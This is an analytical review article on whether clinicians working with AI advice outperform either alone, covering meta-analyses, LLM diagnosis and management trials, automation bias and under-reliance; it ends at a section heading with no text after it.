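When the clinician and the AI are equally good, the pair does better than either alone if the clinician follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. When the AI is much stronger, the clinician has to take nearly all of its advice for the pair to do better. When the clinician is stronger, bad advice can make the pair worse than the clinician alone, as in the bottom row, where the AI supplies 2 good corrections and 3 harmful ones. Real clinicians may follow a strong AI more readily than a weak one, so the rates at which they follow good and bad advice have to be measured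 in experiments.

### Pooled experiments, and what they compare

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept only experiments that scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. That left 106 experiments with 370 measured effects, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few used LLMs. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), and the tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews.

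The meta-analysis has two main results. The combination of human and AI did better than the human alone, by 0.64 on the Hedges' g scale (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). It did worse, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), than whichever did better in that experiment, the human alone or the AI alone. The second result means that an organisation would have done better on the measured task by using the stronger of the two unaided, provided it knew which one that was and was free to use it. It does not mean that AI made people worse at their work. The comparison also slightly favours the stronger of the two, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

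The *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues relies on a narrower result. In experiments where the AI alone beat the human alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71), although people still did 0.74 better with the AI than without it. Where the human was stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). The article describes the first result correctly, but that result applies only where the AI is already the better performer and doesn't show which medical tasks those are.

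Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust an AI's advice on it. They point to an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Some such explanation seems necessary because, as the bottom row of the table shows, a stronger human with fixed habits can easily do worse by listening to a weaker AI. The participants who classified birds must therefore have been fairly selective about the advice they took. But the meta-analysis did not measure this selectivity across its experiments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

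The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, it did better by 0.19, though the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero and the estimate comes from only 34 effects. Naming a diagnosis resembles a decision task, while writing a treatment plan is closer to creation because a clinician can keep their own ideas and add the AI's. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some subtasks to the human and others to the AI, too few to show a clear gain.

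Results vary widely around all these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital choosing a sepsis alert or a chatbot therefore learns little from the average of −0.23.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant meta-analysis because it covers only LLMs in clinical work, but it had very little data to pool. It searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, only two of which reported diagnostic or interpretation accuracy in a form that could be combined. In the pooled estimate, clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. This interval is wide enough to include both a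 large loss of accuracy and a large gain. Its upper limit is impossible for any clinician who is right even a tenth of the time unaided, because their accuracy with an LLM would have to exceed 100%.

In two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together, the gain was 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). But the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The LLM made no clear difference to speed in three studies. It improved the quality of documentation, but factual errors remained in roughly 26% to 36% of cases. Wang and colleagues also note that clinicians with AI did not consistently do better than AI alone in studies that included an AI-only group.

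### Image reading and the radiology exception

Group averages can hide what happens to individual patients. Khosravi and Huo used two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI and the model's own prediction was recorded. The studies supplied 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgment of one case. Khosravi and Huo divided the reads into six settings by experimental design, whether the patient's history was included, and whether the AI gave explanations.

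They scored probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. If a reader gives a probability *p* that the patient has the condition, and *y* is 1 for a patient who has it and 0 for one who does not, then:

- Score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

A reader who gives an 80% probability that the patient has the condition scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. They scored 0.002 to 0.019 higher than unaided clinicians for chest X-rays and 0.071 to 0.084 higher for melanoma. They scored 0.014 to 0.033 lower than the model.

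The evidence for this pattern is weaker than "six out of six" suggests. Two of the four chest X-ray gains over the clinician are small enough to be due to chance. The shortfalls against the model are more certain, with five of the six more than twice their standard error. But the six settings come from only two studies, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. The scoring also penalises overconfidence. A radiologist who says 100% where the model says 80% may make the same treatment decision and still lose more points when both are wrong.

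Even so, the chest X-ray results show that the exception Emanuel and colleagues make for radiology can't cover the whole field, though it may hold for some kinds of image. In all four X-ray settings, the model alone beat the radiologist who had its help. If a radiologist and a model are about equally accurate and miss different things, they are in the third row of the table, where even modest judgement about the advice produces synergy. A new version of the model could move them to the top row. Besides estimating the probability of one condition, radiologists notice things on an image that nobody asked about, and the two studies didn't count that.

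### Physicians with a chatbot

Physicians who use an LLM face a different problem, because they have to ask for advice before they can weigh it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the gap between what an LLM can do and how much physicians gain from using it. The trial gave 50 physicians, 26 attendings and 24 residents, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 as well as the usual references. Graders scored each answer for the accuracy of the differential diagnosis, the reasons for and against each candidate, and the proposed next steps.

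*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the physicians' median score as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and beat the physicians without AI by an adjusted 16 points (2 to 30). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians spent an average of 519 seconds on a case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

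Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial tested none of these explanations. Each problem would need a different remedy. Better prompts would help physicians who never see the correct answer, but wouldn't address the problem of physicians seeing it and dismissing it. The puzzle led Everett and colleagues to run their trial of AI as a first or second opinion.

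Goh's team then studied a different task, management, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Management means choosing treatments, tests and follow-up, and several answers may be reasonable. For example, a doctor might biopsy a lung nodule immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only repeat the scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. The researchers randomized 92 physicians and gave them five cases in which information arrived in stages.

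This time GPT-4 helped physicians, who scored 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Those using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The trial doesn't show that the two are equal, because physicians with GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points worse to 7 points better than the model alone, and the researchers had only 25 answers from the model alone (five attempts at each case).

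The true benefit of LLMs could be much the same for diagnosis and management. The intervals for the two gains overlap, from −4 to 8 in the diagnosis trial and from 2.7 to 10.2 in the management trial. A benefit in management but not in diagnosis would still fit the contrast between creation and decision tasks in the meta-analysis, since a physician can add a forgotten blood test to a plan without abandoning anything.

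### Good advice that physicians left out

A newer trial, with a much stronger model and 100 different cases, shows in more detail what happens to the benefit. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of medical advice that the team later used in a randomized study of physicians. The team includes Adam Rodman, who wants physicians to keep ownership of decisions, and Sumant Ranji, who wants proof from patient outcomes, so the results did not come only from people who favour AI on its own.

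The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice on a patient. The researchers altered details to protect patients' identities and chose ten cases from each of ten specialties. In one, a patient with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and the physician asks whether treatment can continue. GPT-5.5's answer, published as an example of a strong one, was to hold the next dose, contact the oncologist and refer the patient urgently to an allergist. The published example of a weak answer, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

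To score such answers, the team listed 4,249 actions that someone might plausibly recommend, and three physicians rated each one on a nine-point scale. A rating of 7 or more means that a good plan should include the action, and 3 or less means that it should not. Both leaving out a necessary action (an error of omission) and recommending a harmful one (an error of commission) count against the plan. A severe error has 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times. The final score, called F1, combines two weighted shares:

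- Precision = the share of recommended actions that experts judged appropriate
- Recall = the share of appropriate actions that the plan included
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall, for example, scores 64%. The score is closer to the lower of the two figures, so neither a short, safe plan nor a long list of every possible test can score well.

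In April 2026 the team gave six of these cases to each of 101 fully trained generalist physicians in hospitals and practices across the United States. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI products. The order varied between physicians. This crossover design produced 606 written plans, 202 for each condition. An LLM compared the plans with the experts' ratings. On a sample of 1,410 actions, it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

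Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent a message to the study's assistant, though some of the others may have used a different product when the rules allowed it. The difference in plan quality was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had used AI. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the choice to use AI may depend on the physician's skill or how hard the case looks, whereas assignment to a condition does not.

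Assisted physicians still scored below the leading LLMs working alone, and the transcripts partly explain why. When physicians used the assistant, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and those who sent more messages did not write better plans. GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. The physicians also had good ideas that GPT-5.4 did not mention.

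Wu and colleagues calculated how physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added every one of GPT-5.4's recommendations. The merged plans scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the advice GPT-5.4 had given them. The physicians' contributions therefore improved on the model's advice, which is synergy, although only in a hypothetical analysis. Merging the plans also required no skill in judging the advice. A physician writing a plan can often keep both sets of suggestions, unlike the clinician in the opening example, who must choose between two rival diagnoses.

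The merged plans beat "GPT-5.4 as used", meaning its replies to whatever the physicians typed, which was sometimes a brief question about one part of the case. When the researchers tested models alone, they gave them the whole case and asked for a complete plan, so this result does not show that merged plans would beat the best model given a good prompt. A merged plan might also be bad for a real patient, since each test can be reasonable and the whole list still too much for one person to go through.

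### When the second reviewer is another AI

A hospital that wants a second opinion on an AI's plan could ask another AI instead of a physician. Wu and colleagues had a model revise its own answer, had models revise one another's answers in a chain, and had one model merge the independent answers of several others. Some, but not all, of these teams did better than the best single model.

The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Models also improved an average of 2.6 percentage points more when they reviewed another model's answer than when they reviewed their own, presumably because different models make different mistakes. A human reviewer likewise has to be strong and make different mistakes from the model. Physicians in the trial scored lower than the models whose advice they were editing, but they had thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed. The trial did not test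 the reverse arrangement, in which the physician drafts a plan and an AI makes the final revision.

### AI alone against physicians

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared AI with physicians but did not test the two working together. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

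When Microsoft announced an earlier version in 2025, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The objection was sound, and the physicians' two scores in the newer study show that references add about 14 points, but a gap of 47 points remains. Colleagues might narrow it further. IT之家 notes that specialists or teams from several disciplines usually handle cases this complex, and the study did not include them. Their absence explains the 33-point gap on emergency cases less easily.

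Microsoft's study is good evidence that AI alone diagnoses simulated cases better than a generalist alone, but it cannot show synergy because it did not test generalists using MAI-DxO's advice. Suppose its figures carried over to assisted physicians, and the physicians with references were the only ones right in 5% of the complex cases. The AI would then be the only one right in 52%. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a physician whom the AI misled in a fifth of those 5% would have to adopt its correct diagnosis in more than 92% of the 52% to do better than the AI alone.

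The next study may not fill the gap either. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Testing both on real patients would be a considerable advance, but this comparison would not include physicians assisted by the AI.

### Objections to the comparisons

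Almost all of this evidence comes from stored images and written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the facts. The Stanford consultations are better than most in this respect, because a working physician wrote the original question and the researchers tried to preserve its distractions and gaps, but they still added details where a case was too thin to judge. They also produced 1,000 variants of the cases with changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every model did worse on them. A score on one tidy version of a case therefore overstates how dependable the AI alone would be. The researchers did not give the variants to physicians, who might also have done worse.

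Volunteers in an online study have no patient waiting, so they may also send the assistant one message and move on. In a clinic, the stakes are higher but there is often less time, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the results.

Scoring may also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because LLMs write long, thorough answers and many rubrics give points for each correct item. In the 2025 management trial, every extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and wrong answers lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7), so roughly half of the measured benefit may be thoroughness. Some thoroughness is useful to patients, such as when the additional item is a test they needed. A separate rating of potential harm found little difference: 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could have caused severe harm.

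NOHARM handles this better because harmful recommendations lower the score, but it still favours complete plans. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors, and the grading software often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may do routinely without thinking to write down, although the instructions called for them. Wu and colleagues also told the expert raters to ignore cost, and the scoring gave little weight to actions that the experts considered neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, including many wasteful ones.

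Thoroughness could do the most damage by raising costs. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a comparison across 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. A physician who leaves out half of an LLM's suggestions would look careless or prudent depending on whether the scoring rewards thoroughness or low cost. AI recommendations don't have to be expensive, since a version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft tuned for cost still found 81% of the complex diagnoses, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

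However, rewards for completeness cannot explain the whole pattern. A chest X-ray read for one condition has a single right answer, so a longer response does not score higher. The model alone still beat the assisted radiologist. The same goes for Microsoft's cases, where the system had to name the expected diagnosis.

The objection that these studies tested old models has become less persuasive. Most of the pooled experiments predate current LLMs, and both of Goh's trials used GPT-4. But the April 2026 trial used one of the strongest models of its time and found a familiar order, in which physicians with AI did better than physicians without it and the leading models alone did better still. Newer models will probably change the size of the gaps. According to IT之家, much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from the models underneath it, and it worked best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As models improve,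 clinicians move up the opening table, towards the row where synergy requires taking more than nine-tenths of the good advice. Physicians might also come to trust better models more and follow them more closely. None of these trials gave physicians both an older and a newer model to compare, so they cannot show whether trust keeps pace with accuracy.

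## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes and take its good advice?

Automation bias leads clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss what the software did not flag (errors of omission). Under-reliance is the opposite failure. In the NOHARM experiment, for example, physicians left appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans.

Clinicians follow wrong advice from software in ordinary care as well as in experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

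The AI's errors of omission are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a screening service would encounter, so the drop may be a different size in routine screening.

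Withholding an AI's prediction can also mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 US clinicians on treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions led them both to overtreat and to undertreat. When the researchers withheld those predictions, overtreatment returned to its level without AI, but clinicians still left too many patients untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The problem appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

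The same clinicians can follow too much bad advice and too little good advice on the same cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and residents diagnosed images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they then accepted its recommendation, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it.

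If each image had one right diagnosis, these counts imply that when clinicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer at least 84% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer roughly three times in ten. They also changed 33 right answers to wrong ones even though the AI had agreed with the right answer, and neither automation bias nor under-reliance explains those changes.

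### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Suppose two clinicians each disagree with an AI system on 100 cases. In each case either the clinician or the AI is right, and the AI is right in 80. Both clinicians accept its advice 80 times. The first accepts exactly the 80 correct recommendations and finishes with 100 right answers. The second accepts 64 correct and 16 wrong recommendations and finishes with 68 right answers. Their acceptance rates are the same, yet the second clinician would have got 80 answers right by always accepting the AI's advice.

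Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need a separate rate for each, which they can calculate only for cases where they know the correct answer. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "trap" to measure success by trust, reliance and acceptance, because these often fail to capture when AI is useful to a clinician.

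Clinicians' stated trust in AI is an unreliable guide to whether they follow its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found lower trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but participants still accepted half of the wrong ones. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors about their attitudes to AI and then had them choose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. Doctors enthusiastic about AI ended up hardly any closer to its suggested doses than sceptical ones.

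The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports the opposite, that attitudes such as trust consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted AI recommendations. This conflict matters less than it seems to, because even if trusting clinicians do accept more advice, that helps patients only if they can tell which advice to accept. The review found that clinicians often could not.

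Algorithm aversion, a general distrust of AI advice, does not protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes either. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgement when given AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. Their caution kept them from most of the benefit of correct advice, but they still accepted some of the errors.

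### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

In a trial between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes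 the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The scoring plan is in the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, their top diagnosis, and suggesting sensible next steps. A participant with the wrong top diagnosis could therefore still earn points.

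| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average over many trials, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with stronger physicians. If the physicians who received the planted errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on the same advice, then their raw deficit of 11.6 points understates the harm, and 14.0 is the better estimate. The adjustment enlarged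 both differences in the table, as it would if the physicians who received the errors had been somewhat stronger to begin with.

The 14-point gap probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Both groups received unaltered advice in three of the six cases. If the planted errors did not affect performance in those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points. The gap also includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

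Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI. They had also all taken the course, which did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. The same team has since tested whether a warning signal helps.

### A bias about machines, or the ordinary effect of wrong information?

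Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the Lahore trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a bias peculiar to machines. A physician who gets a confident but mistaken opinion from a senior colleague may also misdiagnose the patient. They are right that the trial cannot establish a machine-specific bias, because both groups knew their advice came from ChatGPT and differed in whether it contained errors. The comparison measures the effect of bad advice but cannot attribute any of that effect to the source.

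The missing control is a group that receives the same wrong text under the name of a human expert. Adding a group with no advice gives three quantities:

- Harm from AI advice = score without advice − score with wrong advice labelled "AI"
- Harm from human advice = score without advice − score with the same wrong advice labelled "human expert"
- Part peculiar to machines = harm from AI advice − harm from human advice

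The experiment would also need to include correct advice under both labels, since people who follow an AI more closely do worse when it is wrong but better when it is right. Participants should have reason to think the two sources are equally accurate. Otherwise, they might sensibly defer more to the AI because it has a better track record.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues came closest to this design in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI system in half of the design and from an experienced radiologist in the other half. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists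 rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but that did not stop them from following it.

This supports Zwaan and colleagues, though it doesn't prove that the labels are equivalent. Among the physicians who were not radiologists, the estimated difference between the labels in the effect of wrong advice was about 1.6 times its standard error, so a moderate difference remains possible. The study also had no group without advice, so some wrong answers may have come from difficult X-rays.

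Other comparisons of human and machine advice disagree. In the intensive care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, AI suggestions shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and other doctors' doses shifted them by 70. Only the shift from the AI was statistically significant. But the other doctors' doses were real prescriptions that differed in size from the AI's, so the source of the advice was not the only difference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites older work in which people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

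Zwaan and colleagues' reading is the better supported of the two, but it should not reassure hospitals too much. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves. AI advice can appear for every patient before the clinician has formed a view. An ordinary tendency to follow bad advice could then do more harm than it used to, because clinicians would receive more advice.

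### When the model is biased or the results contradict it

An older experiment, described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, included a baseline without AI, which the Lahore trial lacked. Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The study ran in 2022 and early 2023 and used image models, not LLMs.

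The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A standard model, shown without explanations, raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (0.5 to 5.2). A systematically biased model, whose errors follow a pattern, lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), about four times the gain from the standard model. If both figures applied to a single tool, it would lower accuracy overall once it behaved like the biased model in more than about a fifth of cases.

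Those clinicians never learned whether the model had been right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, let physicians find out in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

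The labels did not predict whether the treatment would help. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

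| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Physicians' average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working treatment, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working treatment, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless treatment, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the labels, physicians also lost evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. Physicians in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. The shortage of untreated patients explains less in the "low sensitivity" group of the second experiment, where a typical physician treated 11 patients and left 19 untreated. The recovery rates were the same, but physicians still gave the treatment nearly half the maximum rating.

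Some of the overrating may have nothing to do with AI. The average ratings for the "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may have judged the treatment by its apparent successes and ignored the patients who got better without it. But that can't explain why they gave lower ratings for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often.

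Neither experiment tested labels from a human or an established guideline. The same team had earlier run a similar experiment with members of the public, without describing the classification as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern. This is another hint that the problem is not limited to AI.

Vinas and colleagues concede that their results cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. Because the disease was invented, physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the classification against, and they are trained to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the first few treatment decisions, but it is harder to apply to the final ratings, which asked about patients whose results the physicians had just seen.

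### Changing a decision after good advice

Physicians do not always ignore AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4. For two of the questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat with the model.

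Half of the physicians were randomly assigned to watch a white man and half to watch a Black woman speak the same script. After they saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, or about 0.7 more correct answers out of four in both groups. The physicians were already more accurate for the Black woman before they saw any advice, which the researchers could not explain, and the gap was still about 15 points afterwards.

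With 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how physicians respond to advice about different patients. The patient's race and sex changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out. GPT-4's suggested answers did not vary with the patient's stated race or sex, so the trial tested whether physicians use the same advice differently for different patients. It does not show how they would respond to biased advice.

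Every physician answered once before receiving AI advice, so some of the gain may come from considering the question twice. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because it received a written summary that stated a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, which physicians had to spot themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's formal risk category was the same with or without the finding.

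Most of the improvement came on the first question, which only 12% of physicians initially got right. The correct choice was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but 62% had initially chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the question again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. The physicians' openness to advice improved their answers because the advice was good in 2023, but it would have confirmed the most common mistake if ChatGPT had recommended the stress test then.

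### Who is most at risk

Less experienced readers do worse in most of the image studies, but experienced readers also fall for errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which an AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

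| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Falsely flagged brain scans called unremarkable, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| A great deal | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The most experienced readers ignored the false aneurysms entirely, but each figure in that column comes from only 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Knowledge of the specific task probably matters more than years in medicine. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected a wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion, and those who knew more dermatology did better.

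Several studies did not find that experience or expertise protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. The dermatologists' results did not differ significantly by career stage, and years of experience barely predicted how closely the intensive care doctors followed the AI. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate overall than the other physicians, but wrong advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount.

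Experienced clinicians also run more risk of rejecting good advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, while senior residents accepted it in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Professors were right in 42% of their rejections, compared with 17% (8 of 48) for junior residents, but most of the professors' rejections still led to a wrong diagnosis.

AI can also make junior clinicians more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their mammogram readings. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the AI had sometimes drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. That change in confidence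 would not show up in an accuracy score, but it could affect whether a resident asks a senior colleague for help.

There is little evidence in the results of Gaube and colleagues that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others. Each radiologist saw two pieces of wrong advice, and 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times, while another 28% never did. If every radiologist had had an even chance of being misled each time, both figures would have been about 25%. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

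The evidence on time pressure is mostly opinion. The Lahore trial record lists busy clinics, financial incentives for speed and fatigue as conditions that could worsen automation bias, but the trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes, so it did not test them. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, thought that the breadth of their work and the lack of colleagues to consult made them more likely to accept an LLM's suggestion without checking it enough. A rushed clinician would plausibly check advice less, but might also skip optional advice altogether, so time pressure could increase both over-reliance and under-reliance.

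### Why one session says little about the hundredth

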